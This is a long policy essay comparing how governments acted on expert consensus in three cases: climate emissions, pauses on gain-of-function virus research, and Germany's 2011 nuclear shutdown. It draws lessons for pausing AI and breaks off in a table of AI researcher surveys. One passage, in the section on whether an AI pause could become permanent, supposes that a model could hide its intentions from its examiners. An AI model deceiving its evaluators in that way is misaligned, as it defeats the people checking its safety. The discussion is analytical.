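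Growth in carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels has slowed from about 3 percent a year in the 2000s to 0.8 percent a year over the last decade, according to Global Carbon Project's *Key Targets 2025* (2025). The same group's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a fall of 0.4 percent in 2026, partly because conflict in Iran has disrupted oil supplies. But the group expects total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation and peat fires, to rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. That would be the most in any year, according to Katz-Rosene's *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (2026). In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme called a breach of the 1.5°C limit "inevitable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

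### Costs, benefits and who should pay

Giving up CFCs affected a few industries, but coal, oil and gas supply about four fifths of the world's energy, so limits on them can raise the price of electricity, heating, transport, steel and food. People notice those higher prices within months. The benefits of the limits are spread across the world and over decades, and many of the people who will receive them are not yet born.

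A country that cuts its emissions alone pays the full cost and gets only a small share of the benefit. The United States did not face this prisoner's dilemma over ozone. Sunstein gave estimates for the Kyoto Protocol of $325 billion in American costs and $12 billion in American benefits. Officials who believed numbers like these had little reason to cut emissions voluntarily, though later studies put the damage from warming much higher.

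Governments also disagreed about fairness. Rich countries had produced most of the carbon dioxide already in the air, while poorer countries accounted for most of the growth in emissions. China now produces 32 percent of the world's fossil emissions, according to the Global Carbon Project. Developing countries argued that those that had grown rich on fossil fuels should cut emissions first. American senators replied that cuts by only some countries would achieve little and send jobs to the rest. Both sides could accept the IPCC's reports in full and still disagree. More agreement among climate scientists would not have settled the dispute, because they had no special authority on who should pay.

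### Organised doubt

Some companies worked to make the climate consensus look weaker than it was. American cigarette makers had shown how to do this. When studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s, they founded a research committee and called for more evidence, and in 1969 a tobacco executive wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". *Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010) traces some of the same people from the tobacco campaign to the climate one. The physicist Frederick Seitz, for example, ran a research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds and later attacked the IPCC.

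In the 1990s the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby of oil, coal and car companies, publicly stressed the uncertainty of climate science. In 1995 its own technical advisers wrote in an internal draft that the basic science of the greenhouse effect was "well established and cannot be denied".

Such a campaign can delay policy without winning the scientific argument, because people who think the experts are divided have a reason to wait. In surveys from 2012 that Cook and colleagues cite, 57 percent of Americans either rejected or did not know that most scientists agreed people were warming the earth. But emissions also grew quickly in countries with little organised denial, and the Senate's conditions in 1997 were about money and fairness. Organised doubt probably delayed American policy by years, but it explains much less of the growth in world emissions.

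### Experiments on telling people about the consensus

John Cook argued in Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming* that correcting false doubt should help bring about action, because people who learn that scientists agree will want something done. In 2015 van der Linden and colleagues proposed that belief in the consensus is a "gateway" to support for action. People who raise their estimate of how many scientists agree become somewhat more convinced of climate change and more worried about it, and their worry increases their support for action.

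Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ran the largest international test of consensus messages, reported in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. They recruited 10,527 people online in 27 countries and randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of two messages. One message said that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The other added that 88 percent agree it is a crisis. The researchers registered their design and predictions in advance, but their samples did not represent each country's population.

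They reported effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers. The right-hand column converts this to the share of the control group that would score below the average reader of the message.

| Outcome, for the 97 percent message | Effect (*d*) | Share outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate perception of the consensus | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief in climate change and its human cause | 0.06–0.10 | 52–54% |
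| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | no direct effect found | – |

If the messages had no effect, the figure would be 50 percent. So people learned about the consensus but barely changed their other views. Adding that scientists see a crisis made no further difference, which suggests that a stronger expert statement may not succeed where a weaker one failed. The messages worked best on people who had underestimated the consensus, including people on the political right and those with little trust in climate scientists, so they did not backfire.

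Van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern when they combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message moved perceptions of the consensus by 0.55 on a similar scale and beliefs about the facts by 0.12. Repeating a message for years might do more. None of these experiments tested officials, who can question experts directly and have other reasons to care about what the experts agree on.

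### The United States withdraws its own finding

American law once tied climate regulation directly to an expert judgement. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, so EPA had to regulate them in vehicle exhaust if it found that they endangered public health or welfare. EPA made this "endangerment finding" in 2009. The requirement worked rather like a halt criterion written into law, since the agency had to regulate once it accepted the evidence.

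President Trump began withdrawing the United States from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office in January 2025, and a year later he ordered it out of the 1992 convention and the IPCC. In July 2025 EPA proposed to rescind the endangerment finding, relying partly on a draft report by five critics of mainstream climate science whom the Energy Department had recruited. The National Academies answered in September that the evidence of harm was "beyond scientific dispute".

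On 12 February 2026 EPA rescinded the finding anyway and repealed every vehicle standard that depended on it (Johansson 2026, *GHG Standards Repeal*). In September the agency repealed most of its carbon standards for power plants. States, cities and environmental groups have challenged the repeals in court, and by 8 December no court had issued a final ruling.

EPA argued that the Clean Air Act did not give it this power and that regulating American vehicles would be futile because it would hardly affect the world's climate, so it did not need to win the scientific argument. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), a post by a blogger who opposes the challengers, quotes their court motion as saying that the final rule "purported to eschew reliance" on the five critics' report. A government can therefore set aside a consensus while barely disputing the science. It could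 do the same with criteria for halting AI, even if every researcher still accepted them, unless courts or a legislature prevented it.

### What the consensus did achieve

Emissions would probably have been even higher without the scientific consensus. The UN Environment Programme's October 2026 report, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) counts 40 economies that grew between 2016 and 2025 while significantly cutting their fossil carbon dioxide emissions, up from 22 in the previous decade.

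Since 2005 the European Union has capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry and made companies hold a tradable permit for each tonne they emit. Bayer and Aklin (2020) compared emissions in the regulated sectors with an estimate of what they would have been without the scheme. They found that it prevented about 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8 percent of the EU's total emissions over those years, even though permits were cheap for most of that time.

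By 2025 the European Union's net emissions were 39 percent below their 1990 level, while its economy had grown by 74 percent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU greenhouse gas emissions fell in 2025, but nine countries lagged behind* (2026). Part of the fall in emissions came from the collapse of much of eastern Europe's heavy industry after 1990, rather than from policy. But it is hard to imagine governments creating a carbon market if scientists had still been arguing about whether carbon dioxide warms the earth.

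The European cap was politically possible partly because it started loose and tightened over many years, so no industry had to stop. Such gradual limits have not been enough. The UN Environment Programme estimates that the world would have to cut emissions by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035 to return warming to 1.5°C by 2100 with as little overshoot as possible. Governments' latest pledges, if fully kept, would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent.

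## Research on enhanced viruses: a funding pause while experts disagreed

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for a class of virus experiments while specialists were openly arguing about whether the experiments were too dangerous. This was roughly the reverse, on a much smaller scale, of what happened with climate change, where emissions kept rising even though scientists agreed.

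Gain-of-function research, broadly defined, gives an organism a new or stronger property, and much of it is harmless. Here the term means work that may make a virus more harmful or more transmissible. Researchers who do this work hope to learn which natural viruses could cause a pandemic, and to prepare vaccines and drugs. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and cause a pandemic.

### The bird flu papers and the 2012 moratorium

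By 2011 the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. That year two NIH-funded teams reported making altered H5N1 viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led the teams.

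The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that people might misuse, worried that somebody could copy the work, so in December 2011 it asked the journals to leave out the details. In March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts, the board changed its mind. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and the journals soon published both in full.

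In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, promised to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the voluntary moratorium lasted a year. They paused even though they mostly thought their work was already safe, because they wanted time to explain its benefits to everybody else. Berg's committee, by contrast, had asked in 1974 for time to find out how dangerous its experiments were.

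The researchers ended the moratorium in January 2013 for countries that had settled their rules. The United States had not, but Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reported new American policies the following month. The reach of such policies was already in doubt. A timeline by Third World Network, a campaign group that opposed the research, records an Erasmus scientist saying that he might ignore NIH's restrictions, even though NIH helped fund his institute.

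### Three accidents and two statements

In June 2014 a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, passed on anthrax samples that it wrongly believed were dead. The mistake may have exposed as many as 75 scientists, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. In July workers found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storeroom on the NIH campus. A week later the CDC disclosed that another of its laboratories had shipped a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. Nobody fell ill, and none of the three incidents involved an enhanced virus.

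A group of critics happened to form just as the public was learning about the accidents, according to Stanford Medicine's *5 questions David Relman on risks of creating new pathogens* (2014). On 14 July the group, called the Cambridge Working Group (2014), wrote in a statement with 18 original signatories that American laboratories were having incidents with regulated pathogens more than twice a week. It added that new flu strains, once established in people, had historically infected at least a quarter of the world's population within two years. The group wanted experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens "curtailed until there has been a quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of their risks and benefits.

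Scientists for Science, a rival group, answered that researchers could study dangerous pathogens safely and had to do so to understand disease. Its members thought good facilities and well-trained staff protected the public better than limits on types of experiment. They also pointed out that biologists in 1975 had faced almost no rules, whereas committees now reviewed this work at several stages. CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens* reported that Fouchier and Kawaoka belonged to the group.

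The group's members wrote that nobody can accurately weigh the risks of such research against its benefits, because the results are often unanticipated and accrue over time. This argument seems weaker than their others because, if it is true, nobody can show that the benefits are larger either.

The critics' "consensus statement" recorded only the agreement of its signatories, who did not all want the same thing. In a comment collected in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022), two signatories explained that they saw important benefits in the research and had never supported a moratorium. Both had signed mainly because they wanted a discussion, and one had also signed the opposing statement.

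### How far apart the estimates were

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard and a leading critic, put numbers on the danger. Past records suggested about two accidental infections for every thousand years of work in a high-containment laboratory. Ten laboratories working for ten years make 100 laboratory-years, so the chance of at least one infection is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18 percent

If one such infection in ten spread widely, the programme would have about a 2 percent chance of starting a pandemic. A pandemic that infected a quarter of the world and killed 1 percent of those infected would kill about 18 million people. The expected toll of a decade's research would therefore be more than 300,000 deaths.

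Fouchier rejected the inputs because his laboratory had far more safeguards than an average one, including vaccinated staff, and because a virus that spread among ferrets might not spread among people. He estimated that such work would start a chain of infections less often than once in 30 billion years. The two men differed by many orders of magnitude on a factual question that each was well qualified to judge.

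### The pause

On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would release no new money for research reasonably expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. Scientists could still study natural strains, and the head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

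Only part of the pause was mandatory. In an FAQ a month later, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that it had stopped work under existing contracts, while scientists with existing grants were pausing voluntarily. Officials also encouraged laboratories without federal funding to join.

NIH first wrote to the leaders of 18 projects. The final count was 21 projects, and 10 of them later received money through exemptions, NIH director Francis Collins said in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Many of the early exemptions went to work on MERS, a disease first identified in 2012, because researchers needed laboratory animals to test treatments on.

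The plan gave each side something it had asked for. The critics got a delay until somebody had assessed the risks. Scientists for Science had suggested that a neutral body such as the National Academy of Sciences organise a meeting, and the government asked the National Academies to hold one. It was easier for officials to act because the specialists agreed that they should discuss the experiments, even though they disagreed about whether the work was too dangerous.

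### The assessment and the 2017 rules

Officials expected the pause to last less than a year, but it lasted more than three. NIH hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits, and Gryphon produced a report of over 1,000 pages. It compared altered viruses with natural ones and found that only some alterations would add much to the danger of existing research. Lipsitch and Fouchier differed most on how often an accident would start a pandemic, but Gryphon did not estimate this because the data on human error in laboratories were too poor.

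In May 2016 NSABB concluded that a small subset of the research needed extra review, and that the government should not fund some studies at all. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, adopted a new framework. BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) reported that proposals to create "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" would go through independent expert review and then to the department. Applicants had to show that no safer method would answer their question equally well, and that the potential benefits justified the risks.

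The new rules changed few minds. Collins did not consider them "a particularly significant change", since NIH had kept assessing and funding some of these experiments during the pause. Lipsitch called the formal review "a small step forward" but thought a proper review would reject such experiments, which he believed had done almost nothing to prepare the world for a pandemic. He also saw a loophole in the test about safer methods. Only dangerous experiments can answer some questions, such as whether a natural strain could become highly contagious, so the most dangerous experiments might pass the test most easily. Richard Ebright of Rutgers University objected that no rule explicitly required the benefits to outweigh the risks.

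The pause mainly delayed the scientists who did the research. Fouchier's approved proposals on two families of bird flu were on hold until it ended. The benefit to the public is harder to estimate. Eleven projects stopped for the full period. If each would have occupied one laboratory, together they would have taken about 35 laboratory-years, and at Lipsitch's rate the chance of an accidental infection was about 7 percent. His inputs then put the chance of a pandemic at about 0.7 percent, which is a large risk, but on Fouchier's inputs the risk was practically zero. Nothing that happened during the pause could show whose inputs were right.

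### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

After 2017 the department's reviewers considered only a handful of projects. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported critics' complaints that the reviewers worked largely in secret. The Covid-19 pandemic then turned a dispute among specialists into a political one. Some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, while others thought the evidence pointed to an animal origin.

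The Biden administration wrote broader rules in 2024, which were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Institutions had prepared for them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to replace the rules. His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), directed agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a new policy was ready, and to end funding for such work in China and in other countries with inadequate oversight. Trump wrote that Covid-19 had "revealed the risk of such practices", although its origin was not settled.

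The order set a 120-day deadline for the new policy, but the policy took more than 14 months. In the meantime, agencies had to decide for themselves what to suspend. NIH issued notices in May and June 2025, and the government suspended 40 projects that year. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the controversy. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, which makes it an unlikely focus for a policy against pandemics. Some of the suspended work concerned antibodies and did not directly involve making a pathogen more dangerous.

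The U.S. government policy of July 2026, which also covers mirror life, applies to all biological agents, whereas the 2014 pause applied to only three groups of viruses. It also prohibits funding for research that meets its definition, while the 2017 framework only required review. A single body reviews borderline proposals and should normally answer within 90 days. A proposal is borderline if relevant experts would generally see more than a trivial likelihood of a dangerous result. The policy therefore still relies on experts agreeing about particular experiments, although they have been unable to agree about the field as a whole.

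Scientists remain divided. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter controls for over a decade, as saying that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that stopping some of the research would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. An officer of the society told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead, much as Scientists for Science had argued twelve years earlier.

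The policy required agencies to send institutions detailed guidance by mid-November 2026. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still listed no NIH guidance for this policy, and the projects NIH had identified remained paused.

### What moved officials

The dates suggest that the accidents mattered most in the 2014 decision to pause funding. Specialists had warned about these experiments since 2011, and officials had responded with review procedures. They paused funding only after the accidents, which NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) gave as the reason for reassessing the research.

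But the accidents alone called for better inventories and training, which the agencies that mislaid smallpox and mishandled anthrax could have introduced without touching research on enhanced viruses. Critics connected the accidents to that research by arguing that if the best laboratories made such mistakes, nobody should trust them with a virus that could start a pandemic. Officials probably needed both the accidents and this argument to pause funding. By contrast, at an October 2014 meeting, NSABB (2014) heard that the Ebola epidemic in West Africa showed why scientists had to study dangerous pathogens.

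The accidents of 2014 harmed nobody, yet they had more effect on policy than three years of argument. This is some evidence against the forum post's prediction that warning shots from AI would change little. In 2025 officials acted without expert agreement that an accident had happened.

Both decisions were easy because the government funded the research. It needed no new law to withhold the money, and the 2014 decision affected 21 projects and no industry. A funder also doesn't have to prove that an experiment is dangerous before declining to pay for it. The burden of proof was on the applicants, so disagreement among experts was enough to justify waiting.

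The pause therefore refutes the strict claim that governments never halt research without expert consensus. It is only weak evidence against the looser claim that governments want more agreement before taking more drastic measures, because it stopped so little research. The 2026 policy is harder to reconcile with the looser claim, since it restricts far more research even though experts are no closer to agreement.

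### Work without American money

In 2017 Lipsitch wanted the moratorium extended to privately funded experiments, which neither the pause nor the framework covered. This gap became visible in 2022, when Boston University was criticized for experiments with altered coronaviruses. The university replied that it had not needed to tell NIH about them because it had paid for them itself.

The 2026 policy narrows this gap a little. Institutions that take federal money for life sciences must now look for dangerous gain-of-function research funded by other sources and report it every year. Trump's order had given officials 180 days to develop a strategy for research without federal funding and to propose any legislation the strategy required. The policy came more than eight months after that deadline, and it only commits a working group to exploring the options.

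The U.S. government's influence over research abroad depends on whom it funds. NIH could hold up Fouchier's proposals in Rotterdam because he wanted its money. American officials had no such power over the laboratory in Harbin, China, that published experiments on the transmission of another bird flu in 2013, unless it wanted American grants. The United States avoids paying for dangerous work in China by ending research funding there, but it also gives up the chance to attach conditions.

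## Nuclear power in Germany: a shutdown without a finding of new danger

In March 2011 the German government stopped the country's oldest nuclear reactors for three months, and that summer parliament closed them permanently and set closing dates for the rest. Nuclear power had supplied about 22 percent of Germany's electricity in 2010, so this halt affected a far larger industry than the American pause on virus research did. Yet specialists had not found German reactors to be more dangerous than they had thought.

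### Opposition before Fukushima

Germans had argued about nuclear power since the 1970s. In 1975 residents occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in the south-west, and the utility eventually abandoned the project. According to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (2011), a political foundation, employers and the big industrial unions both supported the technology, so the dispute did not simply divide left from right. Opponents thought the risk of a major accident, however improbable, was unacceptable in such a densely populated country. Schreurs, in *The Ethics of Nuclear Energy*, describes how the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 each eroded support.

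In 2002 a government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law to phase out nuclear power. Each plant could produce a fixed amount of electricity before it had to close. Operators could transfer unused amounts to newer plants, and the law set no final date. Chancellor Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition, which took office in 2009, wanted nuclear power as a "bridging technology" until renewable energy could replace it. In December 2010 the coalition extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. More than 100,000 people had joined a human chain that April to protest against the plan.

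Baden-Württemberg, a state with four reactors, was also about to hold an election, on 27 March 2011. Merkel's party had governed it since 1953, and the state's premier, Stefan Mappus, had campaigned to let reactors run longer.

### Four days in March

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Water flooded the emergency generators in the basements, cooling failed, and three reactor cores melted.

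The state of Hesse supervised the two reactors at Biblis. Its regulators concluded the next day that such an accident could not happen there, and by 14 March they had recorded that Fukushima gave no urgent reason to shut the plant. *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (2016), the report of an inquiry by Hesse's parliament, the Hessischer Landtag, found that nobody in Berlin had consulted them. On the afternoon of 14 March, Merkel announced a three-month moratorium on the lifetime extension and a safety review of all 17 reactors. She argued that if an advanced country like Japan could not prevent such an accident, Germany could not keep relying on its old assumptions.

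Merkel told the inquiry that "moratorium" was still a very political term at that point. Suspending the extension would have closed only one reactor, Neckarwestheim 1, because the others had not yet generated all the electricity they were allowed under the 2002 law. The environment ministry therefore proposed shutting the seven oldest plants, whose designs dated from the 1970s, and the premiers of the affected states agreed on 15 March. An eighth plant, Krümmel, had been out of service since 2007 and stayed shut.

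Gerald Hennenhöfer, the ministry official who devised the plan, testified that nobody yet knew what had gone wrong in Japan. The methods for calculating whether a reactor could survive an earthquake might have been faulty, and Germany used such methods too. This was a reasonable argument for a short pause to learn more, though it also applied to newer reactors.

At the end of March, the government was saying that the safety checks would determine whether reactors closed for good, as DW reported in *Testing times* (2011). But environment minister Norbert Röttgen had already said on 14 March that he did not expect the suspended plants to restart. According to leaked minutes, economics minister Rainer Brüderle told industry leaders the same day that politicians were under pressure from the coming elections and that their decisions were not always rational. Brüderle said the minutes misquoted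 him. Merkel's party then lost the election in Baden-Württemberg, and the state got Germany's first Green premier.

### What the Reactor Safety Commission found

The Reactor Safety Commission, which advises the environment ministry, had two months for its review. The operators had two weeks to answer its questions, according to the Ambassade de France (2011). The commission presented its report on 17 May. An American campaign group, the Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League, attached a translation of the report's main chapter to *Recent Events at Fukushima, Japan* (2011).

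The commission considered a tsunami comparable to the one that caused the Japanese accident practically impossible in Germany. Fukushima's design had been inadequate even for a tsunami expected about once in 1,000 years, whereas every German plant had a significant margin above the flood expected once in 10,000 years. German plants also had more emergency generators, at least two of them protected against outside hazards, and at least one additional power supply.

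For more extreme events, the commission graded the plants on up to three levels of robustness. Age did not consistently predict the results. Biblis, one of the oldest plants, reached the top level for flooding because of its location and layout, while Unterweser, also among the seven, was not shown to meet even the lowest. Operators had added emergency systems to some old reactors, which made them very robust in particular respects.

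The seven oldest reactors did worst on aircraft crashes. Four had not yet been shown to fully withstand the crash of a light fighter jet, and the other three had been shown to withstand nothing heavier. Newer reactors had been shown to survive the crash of a heavier military jet, but no reactor had been shown to survive that of a large airliner. The commission had been grading protection against aircraft since 2001, so Fukushima did not reveal this weakness.

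The commission's review was also incomplete. The ministry had asked whether the plants' design limits were correct, but the commission had not yet reviewed that. It assumed, without checking, that each plant complied with its licence. It had no time to derive its grading criteria from scientific analysis, so it mostly postulated them. Germany submitted its report for a wider European review only on 31 December, according to *The European stress test in Germany*, months after the decision to close the plants.

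The experts had therefore found no new danger, but they had not certified the plants as safe against every hazard. The Umweltbundesamt, the federal environment agency, notes in *RSK publishes safety review report* that the experts made no specific recommendation on whether to close the seven oldest plants.

### What the Ethics Commission argued

Merkel had also appointed a 17-member commission to consider the ethics of energy supply. A former environment minister and the head of the national research foundation co-chaired it. The members included a cardinal, a Protestant bishop, the sociologist Ulrich Beck, a trade union leader and the chief executive of the chemical company BASF, but no specialist in reactor safety.

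The Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply wrote in its report of 30 May, *Germany's energy transition* (2011), that Fukushima had changed how people saw the risks of nuclear energy, but not the risks themselves. People had seen an accident in a highly developed country, and weeks later nobody could say how far the damage would extend. They had also seen that a safety assessment is only as reliable as its assumptions, such as the maximum height of a tsunami. The commission held that society's value judgements came before the technical and economic questions.

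The members disagreed about how to make those judgements. Some rejected nuclear power categorically. Engineers usually measure a risk by multiplying the damage from an accident by its probability, so a very large disaster can look acceptable if it is improbable enough. These members objected that nobody can put limits on the worst nuclear accident, and that nobody is entitled to impose such a possibility on others. The rest thought that every energy source carries risks and that a society should compare them, taking probability into account. By their reasoning, one country could sensibly keep nuclear power while another gave it up.

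Both groups nevertheless thought that Germany should close its reactors as soon as it could replace them with less risky sources, and that it could do so within ten years. A supporter of nuclear power could accept this conclusion if safer replacements were available.

On 30 June the Bundestag, the federal parliament, voted for the phase-out by 513 to 79. The new law took effect on 6 August, permanently closing eight reactors and setting closing dates for the other nine, with the last due to close at the end of 2022. After Russia cut off gas supplies, the government kept the final three running until 15 April 2023.

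This case disproves the strict claim that governments never impose a halt without expert consensus. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* described it as "largely unanimous opinion" that Fukushima had revealed no new or greater risks to German plants. The case is also hard to reconcile with the looser claim that governments want more agreement for more drastic measures, unless agreement among voters and parties can replace agreement among experts.

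How drastic the 2011 law was depends on which earlier law it is compared with. It cancelled an extension that had given 17 reactors an average of 12 more years of production each, or roughly 200 reactor-years in total, but the companies had held that extension for only a few months. The court found that, compared with the 2002 law, Vattenfall lost about four and a half years of one plant's output and RWE about four, while the other two operators could use their full production allowances. Parliament had already decided in 2002 to give up nuclear power, and Fukushima led a reluctant government to return to that decision.

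### Why the order failed in court and the law mostly survived

RWE, which owned Biblis, sued in April 2011 over the three-month shutdown. Hesse had issued the order on instructions from Berlin, under a section of the Atomic Energy Act that lets regulators stop a plant if it breaks the rules or if radiation from it may endanger people. In February 2013 Hesse's highest administrative court ruled the order unlawful, on two independent grounds:

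- Hesse had not given RWE a proper hearing beforehand.
- The legal conditions for a shutdown were not met, the ministry had not exercised its discretion properly, and closing the plant was disproportionate.

The Federal Administrative Court then dismissed Hesse's appeal, calling the failure to consult RWE "a substantial procedural error", according to World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*.

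A fuller technical justification would not have made up for the missing hearing. It might have helped with the second ground if it had shown a danger, but more technical work would probably have weakened the order. The Öko-Institut (2011), a research institute critical of nuclear power, argued at the time that a suspicion of danger was not enough without a comprehensive assessment, and that nobody had made one for any of the seven plants. Hesse's own regulators had looked and seen no need for a shutdown. Their superiors could perhaps have based a case on the risk of aircraft crashes, but then they would have had to explain why a weakness they had tolerated for years required closure within days.

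Merkel's chief of staff told the inquiry that the government had not seriously considered a law because passing one would have taken at least a few weeks. Laws held up much better in court. In its 2016 judgment, the Constitutional Court held that permitting a high-risk technology is primarily a political decision, which may depend on whether society accepts the risk. Parliament could react to Fukushima even though it had learned nothing new about German plants from the accident.

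However, the court wrote that a mere wish to follow changing public values will often not justify a sudden change of policy that devalues protected investments. It treated nuclear power as a special case because accidents are extremely unlikely but potentially enormous, so judgements about it depend unusually heavily on public acceptance. The companies could not claim compensation for most of the extension, since it had been a political gift. They were entitled to some compensation for the electricity allotted in 2002 that RWE and Vattenfall could no longer produce, and for investments made between December 2010 and March 2011 in reliance on the extension.

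In *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), the court found that the legislature had still not provided adequate compensation. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the four operators about €2.4 billion, including €1.4 billion to Vattenfall and €880 million to RWE. In return, the operators ended their legal disputes over the phase-out.

Companies filed separate, smaller claims over the original three-month shutdown. RWE sought €235 million, according to World Nuclear News' *German court rejects EnBW's nuclear compensation claim*. EnBW lost its suit for €261 million because it had not challenged the order when it was issued, according to DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case*. A government that halts an industry on weak legal grounds may therefore pay little if the companies choose not to challenge the order, as most chose not to in 2011.

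### What the phase-out cost

Compensation was probably a small part of the shutdown's total cost. The best-known estimate of that cost comes from the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha, who used hourly data and a machine-learning model to predict how much each German power plant would have produced with and without the closed reactors. Most of the replacement electricity came from coal plants and imports. Their 2019 working paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70 percent of it from some 1,100 additional deaths a year caused by air pollution. The version published in 2022 gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The economists concluded that the closures were worthwhile only if people greatly overestimated the probability or the cost of a nuclear accident.

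Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato (2019) estimated that Germany could prevent about 16,000 deaths by 2035 if it closed coal plants instead of its remaining reactors. They based this on typical death rates for each source of electricity. Their figure is larger partly because they covered more years and assumed that the reactors would replace coal throughout.

Defenders of the phase-out reply that coal power in Germany declined over the 2010s as wind and solar grew, and that the closures encouraged this growth. If the closures did so, a comparison that holds renewable energy constant exaggerates the harm. However, the government had set its target of 35 percent renewable electricity by 2020 before Fukushima and did not raise it in 2011, so the closures' effect on renewable growth was probably modest at first. The estimated cost in dollars also depends on the value assigned to a life. The working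 paper's figures work out to nearly $8 million per death. Since air pollution mostly kills old people, assigning a value to each lost year of life instead would give a lower total.

Even with these corrections, the estimates undermine the Ethics Commission's compromise. Its members could agree because they expected less risky sources to replace the reactors, but for some years coal replaced much of the lost output. The estimates don't refute the members who rejected nuclear power categorically, since those members denied that anyone could weigh a possible catastrophe against ordinary deaths.

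### Could an AI pause become permanent in the same way?

Some writers on AI cite the German moratorium as a warning that a temporary AI pause could turn into an indefinite ban. If companies had to prove that a new model was safe before development resumed, they might never be able to, because a model could hide its intentions from its examiners. People with other reasons to oppose AI, such as fear of losing their jobs, might campaign to keep the pause. Computer chips would also keep improving during the pause, so governments might hesitate to end it for fear of a sudden jump in capabilities.

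Germany supports the point about other motives better than the point about proof. The minister responsible expected the closure to be permanent before the review had begun, and failing a safety test was not why the reactors stayed shut. A large movement had wanted for decades to end nuclear power, the law had required it until three months earlier, and most opposition politicians were eager to restore that law. The American pauses on recombinant DNA and enhanced viruses had no comparable movement behind them, and both ended. Whether a pause in AI development would last probably depends more on how many people already want AI stopped for good than on the pause's official length.

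## What AI researchers agree and disagree about

Germany closed reactors even though its safety experts had not found them more dangerous than before. Officials who wanted expert support for halting AI would get a mixed answer. Most researchers who reply to surveys accept that future AI could be catastrophic, but nothing suggests that most of them think a system now being built could be. Support for slowing AI development seems to have grown by late 2026, though it is unclear how much of that support extends to a halt.

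### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey in October 2023. It invited about 20,000 researchers, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report a larger survey by University College London (UCL), which emailed almost 100,000 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a much smaller group, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as bad.)

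| Survey | Researchers who answered | Share of those invited | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2,778 | about 14% | How likely is AI to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"? | Half said 5% or more |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 | about 4% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
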